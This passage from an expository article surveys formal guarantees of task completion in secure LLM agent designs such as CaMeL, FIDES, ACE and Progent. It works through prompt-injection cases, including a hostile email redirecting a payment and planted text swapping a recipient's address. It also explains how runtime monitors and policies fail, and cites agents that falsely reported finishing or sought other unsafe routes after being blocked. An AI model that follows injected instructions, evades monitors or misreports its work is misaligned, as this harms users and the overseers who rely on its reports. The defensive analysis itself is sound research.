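# Task completion guarantees in provably secure LLM agent architectures

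## What a guarantee of task completion could mean

A language model agent is a program in which a language model chooses or fills in calls to tools, which are functions that search an inbox, move money, edit files or send messages. Much of the text it reads comes from people other than its user. These people can put instructions in an email or web page, and the model may follow them as if the user had given them. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Tests against known attacks cannot settle whether a defence will hold. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites work by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences. Some researchers have therefore moved the protection out of the model and into ordinary code around it, because they can prove theorems about that code. A provably secure agent architecture comes with a theorem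 that, roughly, the agent takes no action that a stated policy forbids, whatever the hostile text contains and however the model responds to it.

That theorem rules out certain actions by the agent, but it does not show that the agent does what the user asked. "Guaranteed completion" can also mean several things, some much stronger than others.

### The electricity bill

A user types, "Pay the electricity bill in my inbox and tell my flatmate it's paid." Her assistant can search the inbox, read an email, pay an amount to a payee, ask her to approve a payment, and send a message. The emails are untrusted content, meaning that someone other than the user may have written them. The electricity company wrote the bill, but a stranger may have written the email below it, which asks the assistant to send 500 euros to a new account.

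In the architecture that Dongol analyses, a trusted planner turns the request into a plan: find the bill, extract the payee and amount, get approval, pay, and message the flatmate. The planner fixes this plan before the agent reads any untrusted content. Every tool call then goes through a runtime monitor, trusted code that allows or denies the call before it takes effect. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design, splits the language model in two. A privileged model writes the plan as restricted Python code. A quarantined model, which cannot call tools, reads the email and returns values such as the amount due. Text in the email therefore cannot add a step to the plan, though it can still corrupt the amount.

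The task requires untrusted content, because the account number and the amount appear only in the email. A design that prevents anything in the inbox from influencing a payment is very secure, but it cannot pay the user's electricity bill.

### Safety and liveness

Proofs about an agent are proofs about its traces, where a trace is the ordered record of tool calls and results in one run. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks*, also record the state of the environment after each completed call. A property is a set of traces, and an agent has the property if every trace it can produce belongs to the set.

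Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the classification that the agent literature still uses. A safety property rules out some bad thing. If a trace $\sigma$ breaks the property $P$, there is an identifiable point after which no continuation $\beta$ can repair the damage:

$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\;\forall \beta:\; \sigma_{\le i}\,\beta \notin P$$

Here $\sigma_{\le i}$ is the trace up to step $i$. A liveness property requires some good thing, and it is never too late for it. Every finite trace $\alpha$ has a continuation that satisfies the property:

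$$\forall \alpha\;\exists \beta:\; \alpha\beta \in P$$

For the bill, a natural safety property is that the agent never pays anyone an amount which the user has not approved for that payee. Temporal logic extends ordinary logic with operators for time. With $\mathbf{G}$ for "at every step" and $\mathbf{O}$ for "now or at some earlier step", the rule reads

$$\mathbf{G}\;\forall x,a\;\bigl(\mathit{pay}(x,a) \rightarrow \mathbf{O}\;\mathit{approved}(x,a)\bigr)$$

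*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) contains five templates of this kind, including one for transfers and payments. The basic templates require only some matching approval earlier in the trace, and only a refined version binds the approval to a specific object. Without the $x$ and the $a$, the user's approval of 84 euros for the electricity company would also cover 500 euros for the stranger.

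The liveness property is that sooner or later the bank confirms the payment of the bill, and at or after that point the flatmate gets the message. With $\mathbf{F}$ for "now or at some later step":

$$\mathbf{F}\,(\mathit{paid} \wedge \mathbf{F}\;\mathit{told})$$

An agent that reads the bill and then stops violates this property, because Alpern and Schneider treat a finished run as one that repeats its last state forever. But no one can ever tell from the log alone that the property has failed, since the next entry might be the payment.

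A small change in wording can turn a liveness property into a safety property. "The bill gets paid" is a liveness property, but "the bill gets paid by Friday" is a safety property, because nothing that happens later can fix a trace that reaches Saturday without a payment. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* makes the same point about access to a shared resource, where a ban on denying access forever is not a safety property but a maximum waiting time is. The user wants her assistant to pay the bill and pay nobody else, which combines liveness and safety. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. A proof of the safety part alone can therefore be complete and correct without showing that the bill will ever be paid.

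### A monitor that denies everything

Two requirements on monitors come from Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*. Suppose a program proposes the sequence of actions $\sigma$ and the monitor lets the sequence $\tau$ through. The monitor is sound for a policy $P$ if $\tau$ always obeys $P$. It is transparent if it leaves a sequence that already obeys $P$ as it was:

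$$\sigma \in P \;\Rightarrow\; \tau = \sigma$$

Ligatti and colleagues also allow a $\tau$ that differs from $\sigma$ but has the same meaning. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies both definitions to agents, whose payments and emails are irreversible. Ray's version of transparency holds at every step, so the monitor never blocks or alters an action of a compliant run.

A monitor that denies every call is sound for the approval rule and for every other safety policy that some run could satisfy, and no prompt injection can defeat it, but the agent never pays the bill. Schneider's paper on enforceable policies notes that a mechanism that enforces a stricter policy also enforces the original one, even if the stricter policy permits nothing. Dongol applies this to agents. His criterion compares an agent with a reference agent whose model never obeys injected text, with both under the same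 monitor. A monitor that denies every call passes trivially, so Dongol concludes that completion needs a separate check. Statistical guarantees have the same limitation. Ray derives a certificate that bounds how often a monitor with a fallible judge misses violations, and a rule that blocks everything can meet it.

Transparency rules out a monitor that denies everything, provided that the policy permits at least one useful run. Dongol proves that, under stated conditions, an agent is secure in his sense if, when the agent first reads untrusted content, the monitor withdraws every tool that an injection could call. In the bill example, opening the inbox would disable both payments and messages. This monitor is sound and transparent with respect to the policy "no payments or messages after an untrusted read", but the policy itself excludes the task. Dongol makes the same point about a task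 that has to send a reply after reading an email, and adds that his criterion does not detect the loss because the reference agent loses the same ability.

Transparency also doesn't cover what happens after a justified denial. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment with customer-service agents in which enforcement blocked 94% of unsafe actions. Yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they looked for other unsafe routes. This is one study, and Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues call for a replication.

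### Five claims about completion

When a paper on secure agents says something reassuring about completion, it is usually making one of these claims, here stated for the bill:

1. Compliant calls go through. If the user has approved the payment, the monitor does not stop it. This is transparency.
2. The plan has no dead end. At every intermediate step that the plan can reach, some next step is open. This is progress.
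3. A required call eventually happens. Every path through the plan contains the payment.
4. Reported success is real. If the assistant finishes and reports that it has paid, the payment exists. This is partial correctness.
5. The assistant does finish, and by then it has paid the bill and told the flatmate. This is total correctness.

Only the last of these is what a user would understand by a guarantee.

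Progress is the easiest to mistake for it. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, represent a plan as a graph of states whose outgoing transitions carry conditions, or guards. For each state $s$ their verifier computes a formula $\Sigma(s)$ that sums up what the plan's variables can be at that point, and checks that at least one guard $g_i$ must then be true:

$$\Sigma(s) \Rightarrow (g_1 \vee \dots \vee g_n)$$

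Suppose the assistant's plan pays the bill if the amount is at most 100 euros and has no branch for larger amounts. A bill for 140 euros would leave it stuck, so the check rejects the plan before any tool runs. But He and colleagues allow a plan to end in either an accepting state (task completed) or a halting state (cannot proceed safely). A plan that looks at the bill, declines and halts therefore has no dead end, even though the bill goes unpaid. They acknowledge this by defining utility, meaning that the environment reflects the intended outcome, separately from conformance to the rules.

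The claim about required calls goes further, because it requires something to happen. In *MENTOR*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) required their travel agent to check the distance before any booking and to take no flight for short trips. A run that checked the distance and then stopped satisfied both rules, so they added an obligation of the form $\mathbf{F}(\dots)$, which requires an eventual successful booking. Nikolaou and colleagues check similar formulas on a CaMeL plan before it runs, in a logic where $\mathbf{AG}$ means "always, on every path" and $\mathbf{AF}$ means "eventually, on every path". For the bill, the formula would be $\mathbf{AF}(\mathit{call\_pay})$. What the formula guarantees depends on the proposition inside the brackets. Anand and colleagues use one that is true only when the booking tool confirms success. A proposition that records only that the call is present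 is true even if the bank rejects the transfer or the monitor denies the call.

Partial correctness starts from the other end, with the final state. It needs a goal predicate, a formal condition on that state which counts as the task being done. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) has a close relative of the bill: an invoice row must exist, with the right invoice number and the right amount, and a check that looks only for the row would accept a half-finished write. For the assistant the predicate might be

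$$\mathit{Goal} = \text{one payment} \wedge \text{payee} = \text{company} \wedge \text{amount} = \text{bill} \wedge \text{flatmate has message}$$

Partial correctness then says that any run which starts in an acceptable state and reaches "done" ends with the goal true. In the notation of *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), for a program $P$, a condition $\varphi$ on the starting state $s$ and a condition $\psi$ that relates it to the final state $t$:

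$$\varphi(s) \wedge \langle P,s\rangle \longrightarrow^{*} \langle \mathrm{done},t\rangle \;\Rightarrow\; \psi(s,t)$$

This is useful because models do report success falsely. In preliminary experiments for the *Math Foundation Formalization Agent* (2026), a model reported that it had finished while some target theorems remained unproved, and in another case the agent treated its work as done because its own test file had compiled. In *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) prove a guarantee against this for agents that create their own subgoals. The required end state holds if every subgoal closes with valid evidence, no obligation remains open, and the top-level goal closes. For instance, an assistant could not quietly replace "the bank has executed the payment" with "the payment form is filled in". Zhu and Wang state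 that the theorem does not require the agent to find a plan or to terminate.

So an assistant that never reports anything satisfies partial correctness vacuously, just as the monitor that denies everything satisfies the approval rule. Alpern and Schneider class partial correctness as a safety property for this reason. Total correctness also requires termination, a liveness property that makes completion difficult to guarantee. The predicate also carries an assumption. *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation-Obligation Coupling* (2026) proves that sound reports imply correct results only if the component that validates them is adequate for the task, and the proof assumes this adequacy.

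### Premises outside the monitor's control

It helps to see what a proof of total correctness would look like. Let the plan consist of the calls $c_1, \dots, c_n$, and let a trusted interpreter carry it out in order. Assume that

- the calls obey the policy, and they reach the goal if every tool works as documented and every value read along the way is right;
- every tool does return, with its documented effect;
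- the values are right, and the user gives her approval when the assistant asks for it.

Then a transparent monitor allows $c_1$, the tool executes it, the interpreter moves on to $c_2$, and, by induction, the agent stops after $n$ steps with the goal satisfied. The monitor contributes only transparency to this argument.

The first assumption is that the planner, typically a language model, produces a correct plan. A monitor that only allows or denies calls can block a bad call but cannot propose a good one. If the planner leaves out the flatmate, the task fails even though every call in the plan is compliant. Dongol excludes the planner's correctness from the scope of his framework.

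The second assumption is about tools, and formal work tends to adopt it without proof. *$\lambda_A$* (2026), a small programming language for composing agents, proves that a well-typed agent program can always take another step unless an explicit check fails. The proof assumes that external functions always return a result, but real payment services can time out or carry out only half of an operation. In He and colleagues' design, a monitor compares each result with the tool's documented effect and aborts the run when the two disagree. Aborting is the right response for security, since their verification of the plan relied on the documentation, but it leaves the user's bill unpaid.

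The assumption about data is the most awkward, because the attacker supplies part of the data. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues distinguish actions that a monitor can prevent from actions that it can only observe. A monitor can prevent the payment, but it can only observe the arrival of a forged bill or the quarantined model's misreading of 84 euros as 48. If the bill never reached the inbox, no architecture will pay it. Enforcement theory addresses how far a monitor with stronger powers could force completion, and the answer depends on exactly what the monitor must force.

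### Success rates and AgentDojo

Most of what researchers know about task completion comes from benchmarks. A benchmark success rate measures how often a particular agent, using a particular model, completed the benchmark's tasks, so it is not one of the five claims. A system can be proven transparent and still complete none of the tasks if its planner is bad enough. Even a 100% success rate does not guarantee success on the next bill or under an attack that the benchmark does not contain.

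The standard benchmark for secure agents is AgentDojo, which Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built as a set of simulated applications with 74 tools. Its first version has four suites:

| Suite | Tools | User tasks | Attacker goals | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
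| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |

The benchmark has 97 user tasks, which are also run without an attack. Pairing each one with each attacker goal in the same suite gives 629 security cases. In the banking suite, for example, one user task is to pay a bill stored in a text file, and one attacker goal is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Each user task has a small deterministic function that checks the agent's answer and the state of the applications before and after the run, then returns true or false. Debenedetti and colleagues chose code over a language model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

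Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent solves when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent solves the user's task despite an injection, without adversarial side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the attacker achieves their goal.

The benchmark decides whether a task succeeded with a function that is in effect a goal predicate. It evaluates this predicate on single runs, and nobody proves that it holds for all runs. The predicate also covers less than the properties above. According to a comparison by Fu and colleagues, AgentDojo's released rules directly support conditions on a single event or on the final state, but not on a sequence of events or on intermediate states. Such a check can confirm that the payment exists and that the flatmate has a message, but not that the user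 approved the payment before it was made.

The attack success rate has the same weakness as the security proofs, since an agent that does nothing gets the best possible score, zero. *Render Before Reading* (2026), which uses a later version of AgentDojo, reports a case of this in practice. In trials with the model Claude Haiku 4.5, no attack succeeded under the default prompt, but the researchers found in the traces that the model had often put off financial actions that the request left underspecified. They switched to a prompt telling the model that it had enough information to act.

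## First view: prove security and measure completion

The CaMeL, FIDES, ACE and Progent papers all argue from the system's design that hostile text cannot cause a forbidden action, then use a benchmark to measure how often the agent still completes its task. None of them proves completion, and there is a good case for only measuring it.

Attackers can try as often as they like and need to succeed only once. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, points out that a filter that catches 99% of injections fails by the standards of application security, because attackers will look for the other 1%. Security therefore has to hold in the worst case, whatever the model does. An average over typical tasks fairly describes how useful an assistant is, because its users aren't searching for requests that make it fail.

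The two kinds of failure also differ in how easily the user can recover from them. If the electricity bill goes unpaid, she will probably notice and can pay it herself, but she may never get back money sent to a stranger. Li, Mallick and colleagues use similar reasoning in *ACE* to set aside attacks that prevent the agent from making any plan, since these would be easy to detect. On this view, an agent behaves correctly when it "fails closed", meaning that it stops if it cannot show that an action is permitted.

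Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) also note in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* that language models misread requests and make unnecessary calls even when all the data is trustworthy. A theorem about completion would therefore need a premise about the model's competence, which nobody knows how to establish, while a theorem about security can do without one. Developers can also complete more tasks by switching to a better model without changing the security argument, as Costa and colleagues found when they moved FIDES from GPT-4o to OpenAI's o1. In an earlier version of the ACE paper, Li and colleagues (2025) described the aim as a constrained optimisation in which the system should complete a high percentage of tasks subject to the security goals.

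### The dual-model pattern

All of this depends on keeping hostile text away from the model that chooses the actions. In April 2023 Willison proposed separating a privileged model that plans from a quarantined model that reads untrusted text, a split that CaMeL later adopted. When the quarantined model summarises an email, the privileged model receives only a name for the result, such as `$email-summary-1`. It can then ask for the summary to be shown to the user without seeing the text itself. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, add that an orchestrator, which is ordinary software, replaces the name with the real value at the time of the call.

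Willison credits the CaMeL paper, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, with showing him a flaw in the pattern. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and both Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to look up the address and send the document there. But the quarantined model looks up the address, and a line hidden in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The agent then follows its plan exactly and sends the document to the attacker.

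### CaMeL and the payee

CaMeL keeps the two models and adds a record of where each value came from. Its designers chose Python for the plans because language models already write it well. For the electricity bill, the program might look like this:

```python
bill   = find_email("electricity bill")
payee  = ask_quarantined("Account to pay in [bill]", output=Account)
amount = ask_quarantined("Amount due in [bill]", output=Euros)
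pay(payee, amount)
send_message(flatmate, "The electricity bill is paid.")
```

A custom interpreter parses the program into a syntax tree and executes it node by node, tracking which variables derive from which others. Each value carries tags, which the designers call capabilities, that record its source and who may read it. Before a tool call takes effect, the interpreter checks the tags on the arguments against a policy.

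In Willison's example, the policy always permits reading the last email but permits sending one only to a trusted recipient. A similar policy for the bill would always permit the search but permit a payment only to a trusted payee. The first line of the program therefore runs, and `bill` gets a tag for its source, the inbox, where anyone can put text. In the next two lines, the quarantined model reads the email and returns an account number and an amount. The output types ensure that these values have the right form, but the values inherit the email's tag because they come from the email.

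The interpreter now reaches `pay` with a payee that comes from untrusted content. If the account is already on the user's list of trusted payees, the payment goes through without her approval. If it isn't, the system can ask her to approve the payment. She may recognise the electricity company's account and say yes, but if she says no or doesn't answer, the agent does not pay the bill.

The last line shows why a denial must affect the rest of the program. The message to the flatmate has fixed text and a recipient the user named, so a policy on recipients would permit it. If the interpreter skipped the denied payment and carried on, it would send the flatmate a false message without breaking any rule.

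CaMeL's guarantees follow from these two mechanisms. The split between the models keeps emails from adding steps to the program. Because the interpreter checks where arguments come from, a value from a hostile email cannot reach a sensitive tool unless the policy or the user allows it. Willison quotes the designers' claim of "strong guarantees against unintended actions and data exfiltration", and says it is the first such claim he has seen for any defence against prompt injection. The guarantee is only as good as the policy, though. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who treat CaMeL as an instance of what they call code-then-execute, describe an agent that emails today's schedule to the user's boss. An injection in the calendar can still rewrite the body of that email.

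None of this bears on whether the agent pays the bill. The CaMeL paper acknowledges the burden on users, who must write and maintain the policies and answer requests for approval. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking through such policies. CaMeL needs the user's approval to complete tasks that its policy would otherwise block, and each approval relies on her attention. A user who has answered thirty requests may approve the next one without reading it, which lets the agent complete more tasks but weakens her protection.

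Missing information is hard to handle in any dual-model design. Suppose the email contains no amount, only a link to the company's website. The quarantined model could output a sentence explaining this, but the privileged model must not read it, because a stranger may have influenced the wording. The quarantined model can safely return only something much more restricted than free text.

### Labels, hidden variables and short answers in FIDES

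FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, can send back something narrower. While CaMeL's planner writes a whole program in advance, FIDES's chooses one tool call at a time after seeing the earlier results, as most agents do. The system therefore has to track at every step whether the conversation so far contains anything untrusted.

It does this with labels. An integrity label is either trusted ($\mathbf{T}$) or untrusted ($\mathbf{U}$), and a confidentiality label can be the set of people who may read the data. Combining two pieces of data also combines their labels, using an operation called the join ($\sqcup$). The result is untrusted if either piece is untrusted. If Ann, Ben and Cleo may read one document and Ben, Cleo and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cleo may read a text that draws on both.

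Since there is no precise way to trace which part of a prompt influenced a model's reply, FIDES gives the reply the combined label of everything the model saw. This is cautious, and with a simple planner it is crippling. As soon as the text of one email enters the conversation, every later call that the model proposes counts as untrusted. Costa and colleagues' policy for consequential actions such as payments reads

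$$\ell_f \sqcup \ell_1 \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell_n = (\mathbf{T}, \_)$$

where $\ell_f$ is the label on the choice of tool, $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_n$ are the labels on its arguments, and the blank means that any confidentiality label will do. A second policy covers leaks: a call may send an argument through a channel only if everyone who reads that channel may also read the argument.

FIDES keeps the conversation trusted for longer by hiding data in variables, as the dual-model pattern does, but more selectively. When a tool returns a result, the planner compares each field's label with the conversation's label, and replaces the field with a variable name only if showing it would make the conversation less trusted or more confidential. In the researchers' banking tests, the model could see a transaction's amount and date, but not its subject line, which a stranger may have written. The tool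 choice and each argument have separate labels, so a policy can require a trusted choice and a trusted recipient while allowing text from the web in the body of a message.

The short answers come from a quarantined model whose output must fit a schema. FIDES ranks answer types by how much information they can carry, from yes or no, to a choice from a fixed list, to free text, and includes the type in the label. If the planner requests a yes-or-no answer about whether an email contains a meeting request, the answer is still untrusted, but it gives the attacker only one bit of influence. A policy may allow that answer to affect a decision where it would block free text.

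The formal guarantee is a property called explicit secrecy. Take two states of the tools' data, $d_1$ and $d_2$, that agree on everything public, which the paper writes as $d_1 =_{\mathbf{L}} d_2$. Let the agent run from $d_1$, and let $g$ be the combined effect on the data of the steps it took. Explicit secrecy requires

$$d_1 =_{\mathbf{L}} d_2 \;\Rightarrow\; g(d_1) =_{\mathbf{L}} g(d_2)$$

This property means that the same steps leave the same public results, whatever the secrets were. It does not cover what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of steps. If the agent messages a lawyer only when a confidential email mentions a lawsuit, the message reveals that the email mentions one. Costa and colleagues define the property, treating the model as a deterministic function, and state that their labelled loop can enforce it, but they give no numbered theorem for this.

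The designers considered a stronger property, noninterference, which also covers the choice of steps. They rejected it because it would essentially forbid any call with a public effect after any call that might read a secret. Nobody proves completion here, but concern for it influenced which security property the designers were willing to prove.

In FIDES's formal algorithm, a call that breaks the policy aborts the run. In the tested version, the planner instead receives a message that the policy blocked the call, and can try something else.

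### Which tasks remain solvable

Costa and colleagues go further than the other designers in one respect, because they define what it means for a planner to be able to do a task. A task $t$ consists of a request $q$, a set of tools and a set $D$ of possible initial states of the data. For each state $d$, the set $[\![t]\!]\,d$ contains the sequences of actions that solve the task. A planner *realizes* the task, under a given model, if its run is always one of them:

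$$\forall d \in D:\; \mathrm{Loop}^{*}(\sigma_0, d, q) \in [\![t]\!]\,d$$

Here $\sigma_0$ is the planner's initial state and $\mathrm{Loop}^{*}$ is the resulting sequence of actions. Every sequence in $[\![t]\!]\,d$ ends with a final response to the user, so a planner that realizes a task also finishes it. This is effectively total correctness, though the definition does not use that term, and it also lets the data vary. Costa and colleagues use the definition to compare planners but do not prove that any actual model satisfies it. For the comparison, they sometimes require only that there is some model with which the planner would succeed, in effect an oracle that always makes the best choice.

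They then sort tasks by how far the plan depends on the data. A task is data independent if a single sequence of calls, ignoring queries to the model, solves it in every state:

$$\bigcap_{d \in D} [\![t]\!]\,d \neq \varnothing$$

Forwarding the three latest emails is meant to be such a task, but it fits the definition only if the sequence records a reference to the emails rather than their contents, which differ between inboxes. All other tasks are data dependent. Costa and colleagues work through one example of each kind and classify the 97 user tasks in AgentDojo by hand. They report percentages for each suite, and the counts in the last column are calculated from these.

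| Example | Class | How FIDES does it | AgentDojo tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward the top three emails on Slack | Data independent | Passes the emails along in hidden variables | 26 |
| Summarise the top three emails and send the summary on Slack | Data independent, with a query | The quarantined model puts the summary in a hidden variable | 51 |
| Create a calendar event if an email asks for a meeting | Data dependent | The planner reads a yes or no from the quarantined model | 20 |

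More generally, a planner that hides every result and has no way to look inside can solve only data-independent tasks. It receives the same variable names whatever the emails contain, so with a deterministic model it makes the same calls in every state. If those calls always solve the task, then a single sequence of calls solves it in every state, which is the definition of data independence.

That result sets a limit on which tasks a secure design can complete, and none of the other three systems comes with one. However, it applies to a planner much simpler than FIDES. The claims about FIDES itself rest on worked examples. Costa and colleagues say that it should ideally complete all data-independent tasks, which would be 77 of the 97, but this assumes a perfect model and policies that don't check the arguments of a call. Data-dependent tasks also need a looser rule. In the calendar example,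 the decision to create the event depends on an untrusted answer, which technically breaks the rule that only trusted inputs may lead to a tool call. FIDES can do the task only if the rule is relaxed to accept an untrusted yes or no.

The electricity bill shows that the policy can determine whether a task is completed, even when the task's class stays the same. By this classification, the task is data independent with a query: find the email, have the quarantined model extract the account and the amount, pay, and message the flatmate. The choice to pay is trusted because it comes from the user's request. A policy that checks only the choice of tool therefore permits the payment, even when the account belongs to the stranger. A policy that also requires trusted arguments blocks payment to the stranger, but it blocks payment of the genuine bill too.

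As a middle option, the planner could ask the quarantined model to pick the payee from a fixed list of the user's saved payees. The policy could accept the result because a choice from a short list carries little information. The stranger's account would not be on the list, so an email could not cause the agent to pay it. But an electricity company that the user has never paid before would not be on the list either, so the agent could not pay its bill.

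Costa and colleagues inspected the tasks that FIDES failed with GPT-4o and concluded that most of the failures "occur as intended". Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Reading the file makes the conversation untrusted, and the policy then blocks the transaction. The system has worked from a security standpoint, since an attacker wants an agent that follows payment instructions in a file. But the policy blocks the transaction even if the user wrote the file herself, unless someone labels the file as trusted. Costa and colleagues suggest that planners that know the labels and policies could find plans that avoid violations, and leave this to future work.

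### ACE: checking the flow before anything runs

Li and colleagues at Northeastern University consider a stronger attacker, one who wrote an app that the user has installed. This attacker controls both the app's results and its description, which most planners read when deciding what to call. ACE therefore plans without looking at the apps. A model is given only the user's request and an optional trusted description of the setting. It invents the *abstract apps* the task needs, such as a bill reader and a payment sender, and writes a program that uses them.

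A second stage matches each abstract app to an installed one. The system considers each pair separately, so that one app's description cannot keep the model from choosing another. It analyses the resulting program for forbidden flows before anything runs. Each app then runs in its own container, and a trusted orchestrator passes data between them.

The flow check compares data labels with app clearances. In Li and colleagues' example, it rejects a program that loads the user's bank details, which are labelled financial, and passes them to an email app cleared only for personal data. It also catches less direct leaks. If a value decides which branch of the program runs, the check treats everything inside that branch as depending on the value.

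This rule can reject the more careful of two programs for paying the electricity bill. Suppose the user's bank app has clearance for personal and financial data, and her messaging app for personal data only. A program that pays the bill and then always messages the flatmate passes the check because the text of the message is fixed, even though the message might be false. A program that sends the message only if the bank confirms the payment fails the check. Its message depends on the confirmation, which carries the bank app's label, and the messaging app lacks the clearance.

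If no assignment of installed apps satisfies the flow policy, ACE stops with an error message before the agent has done anything, whereas CaMeL's interpreter may deny a call halfway through the program. ACE can also fail because its planner doesn't see which apps are installed, so it may call for an abstract app that none of them can match.

Li and colleagues describe the abstract plan as a hard constraint on what the agent can do when it runs. However, they offer no formal guarantee that their data-privacy protections are sound in the planning language they use, because Python's run-time behaviour is too complex for them to analyse formally. They suggest that such a guarantee would need a purpose-built language. In the earlier version, they also warn that the user must label every source of information, because the check will not detect a leak from a wrongly labelled source.

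The ACE paper contains measurements of completion and one partial claim about it. Li and colleagues count a failure to complete as a security failure when an attacker stops a request from succeeding although the device has everything needed. They demonstrate such a failure in IsolateGPT, an earlier system in which a model reads each app's output before deciding on the next step. A malicious fare calculator returned a warning that criminals were using all such tools, and the model stopped without calling the honest one. In ACE, no model reads the output to decide what to do next. If an app returns text where the program requires a number, it causes a type error, and the user still gets the other fare. Li and colleagues show this in worked examples but don't state it as a theorem.

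They also do not prove that a plan finishes. The planning language includes while-loops, and the flow analysis assumes that each loop runs an arbitrary but finite number of times. This assumption is reasonable when the question is where data can flow. The orchestrator can stop an app that exceeds its time limit, and it then reports the failure to the process running the plan.

### Progent: rules around an ordinary agent

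The lightest of the four designs leaves the agent as it is. In Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, a planner may read as much hostile text as it likes, and the protection consists of rules on its tool calls. A rule for the bill could be:

```text
allow pay when { payee in saved_payees and amount <= 150 }
fallback request user inspection
```

When the agent proposes a call, Progent checks the rules for that tool from highest to lowest priority, with prohibitions before permissions when priorities are equal. It applies the first rule whose conditions hold and blocks the call if there is none. The fallback setting then determines whether the system ends the run, asks the user, or sends the agent a message. The default is a message with the reason for the refusal and a suggestion to try other tools or parameters.

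Shi and colleagues state that, once the rules and the conditions for updating them are fixed, execution is guaranteed to have the security properties the rules specify. This is soundness with respect to the written rules. It assumes nothing about the model, but it covers only what the rules include. It does not cover an injection that makes the agent prefer one permitted product over another, or one that only changes the agent's text.

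Good rules often depend on the task. In one of the paper's banking examples, the user asks for a transfer to Apple without giving an account number. A trusted tool looks up the number, and Progent then narrows the rule so that money can go only to that account. Paying the electricity bill is harder because the account number comes from an email and no trusted tool can confirm it. Since few users will write a new rule for each request, Shi and colleagues also let a language model write and update the rules. They acknowledge that this gives up the guarantee and that Progent does not combine universality, full autonomy and formal security guarantees.

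They also supply two tools for catching mistakes in the rules. A type checker finds conditions that make no sense for an argument, and a solver warns when the conditions of two rules for the same tool overlap. Neither tests whether the rules leave any way to do the task, so a set of rules that blocks every payment passes both.

Progent's main loop runs for at most a fixed number of steps and returns "unsuccessful" if the agent is still making calls at the end. This guarantees that the agent stops, provided that the model and every tool respond, but not that it completes the task. The loop also has no independent check of success. It treats the task as solved when the agent produces a final answer instead of a tool call, so an agent that falsely reports paying the bill after its calls are refused counts as having solved the task.

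### Giving up generality on purpose

The designs so far are for assistants that can take on almost any request, and they accept that some requests will fail. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues instead recommend deciding in advance which requests an agent should handle. Their principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They describe six patterns that apply this principle and say explicitly that the patterns prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks, which they consider a good trade-off.

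How much an agent loses depends on the pattern. In the strictest pattern, the *action selector*, the model translates a request into one of a few predefined actions and never sees the result. This suits a customer service bot that sends people to the right settings page. An agent built this way cannot pay an electricity bill if the amount is in an email, because the model would have to read the email. With *plan-then-execute*, the agent fixes its list of calls first and fills in their arguments from the results. It can then pay the bill, but a malicious email could again change the payee.

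The *map-reduce* pattern gives each document to a separate quarantined model. In the paper's example, an agent must find this month's invoices among the user's files and email them to the accounts department. Each model outputs only whether its file is an invoice. A malicious file can cause its model to misclassify it as an invoice, but its author could have achieved the same with a fake invoice, and the file cannot make the agent send any other file.

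Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the patterns to ten kinds of application, from a database assistant to a medical chatbot, and choose the pattern according to what each application has to do. Completion then depends partly on how the designer specifies the agent's tasks, because failing at a task the designer left out no longer counts as a defect. This works for a booking assistant, whose users want only a few things, but is less useful to someone who wants one assistant for tasks as varied as managing email, banking and messaging a flatmate. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think such general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees as long as both the agents and their defences rely on the current class of language models.

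## Second view: prove before execution that the plan does the task

For security, CaMeL and ACE write the whole plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. The finished plan is a short program, so a checker can search it for missing steps as well as forbidden ones before any tool runs. If the planner has left out the message to the flatmate, the checker can find that omission, which a runtime monitor cannot detect.

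Early checks also catch bad plans while they are still easy to replace. Nikolaou et al. give an example from a security operations centre, the team that watches a company's network for intrusions. Company policy requires the incident response team's approval before the agent isolates a host (cuts a machine off from the network). If the plan has no approval step, CaMeL blocks the isolation only when the run reaches it, after the agent has used time and tokens to analyse the alert. He et al. describe a worse consequence of late refusals: earlier actions may already have left the agent in a state it can't recover from. An agent that cancels a customer's old flight and then finds that it isn't allowed to book the new one leaves the customer worse off than if it had never started.

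Two systems from 2026 take this approach. CaMeLoT adds a checking stage to CaMeL, and Soteria is a separate design with its own planning language. In both, a person or a language model must first write the requirements as formulas.

### From Python code to a model checker

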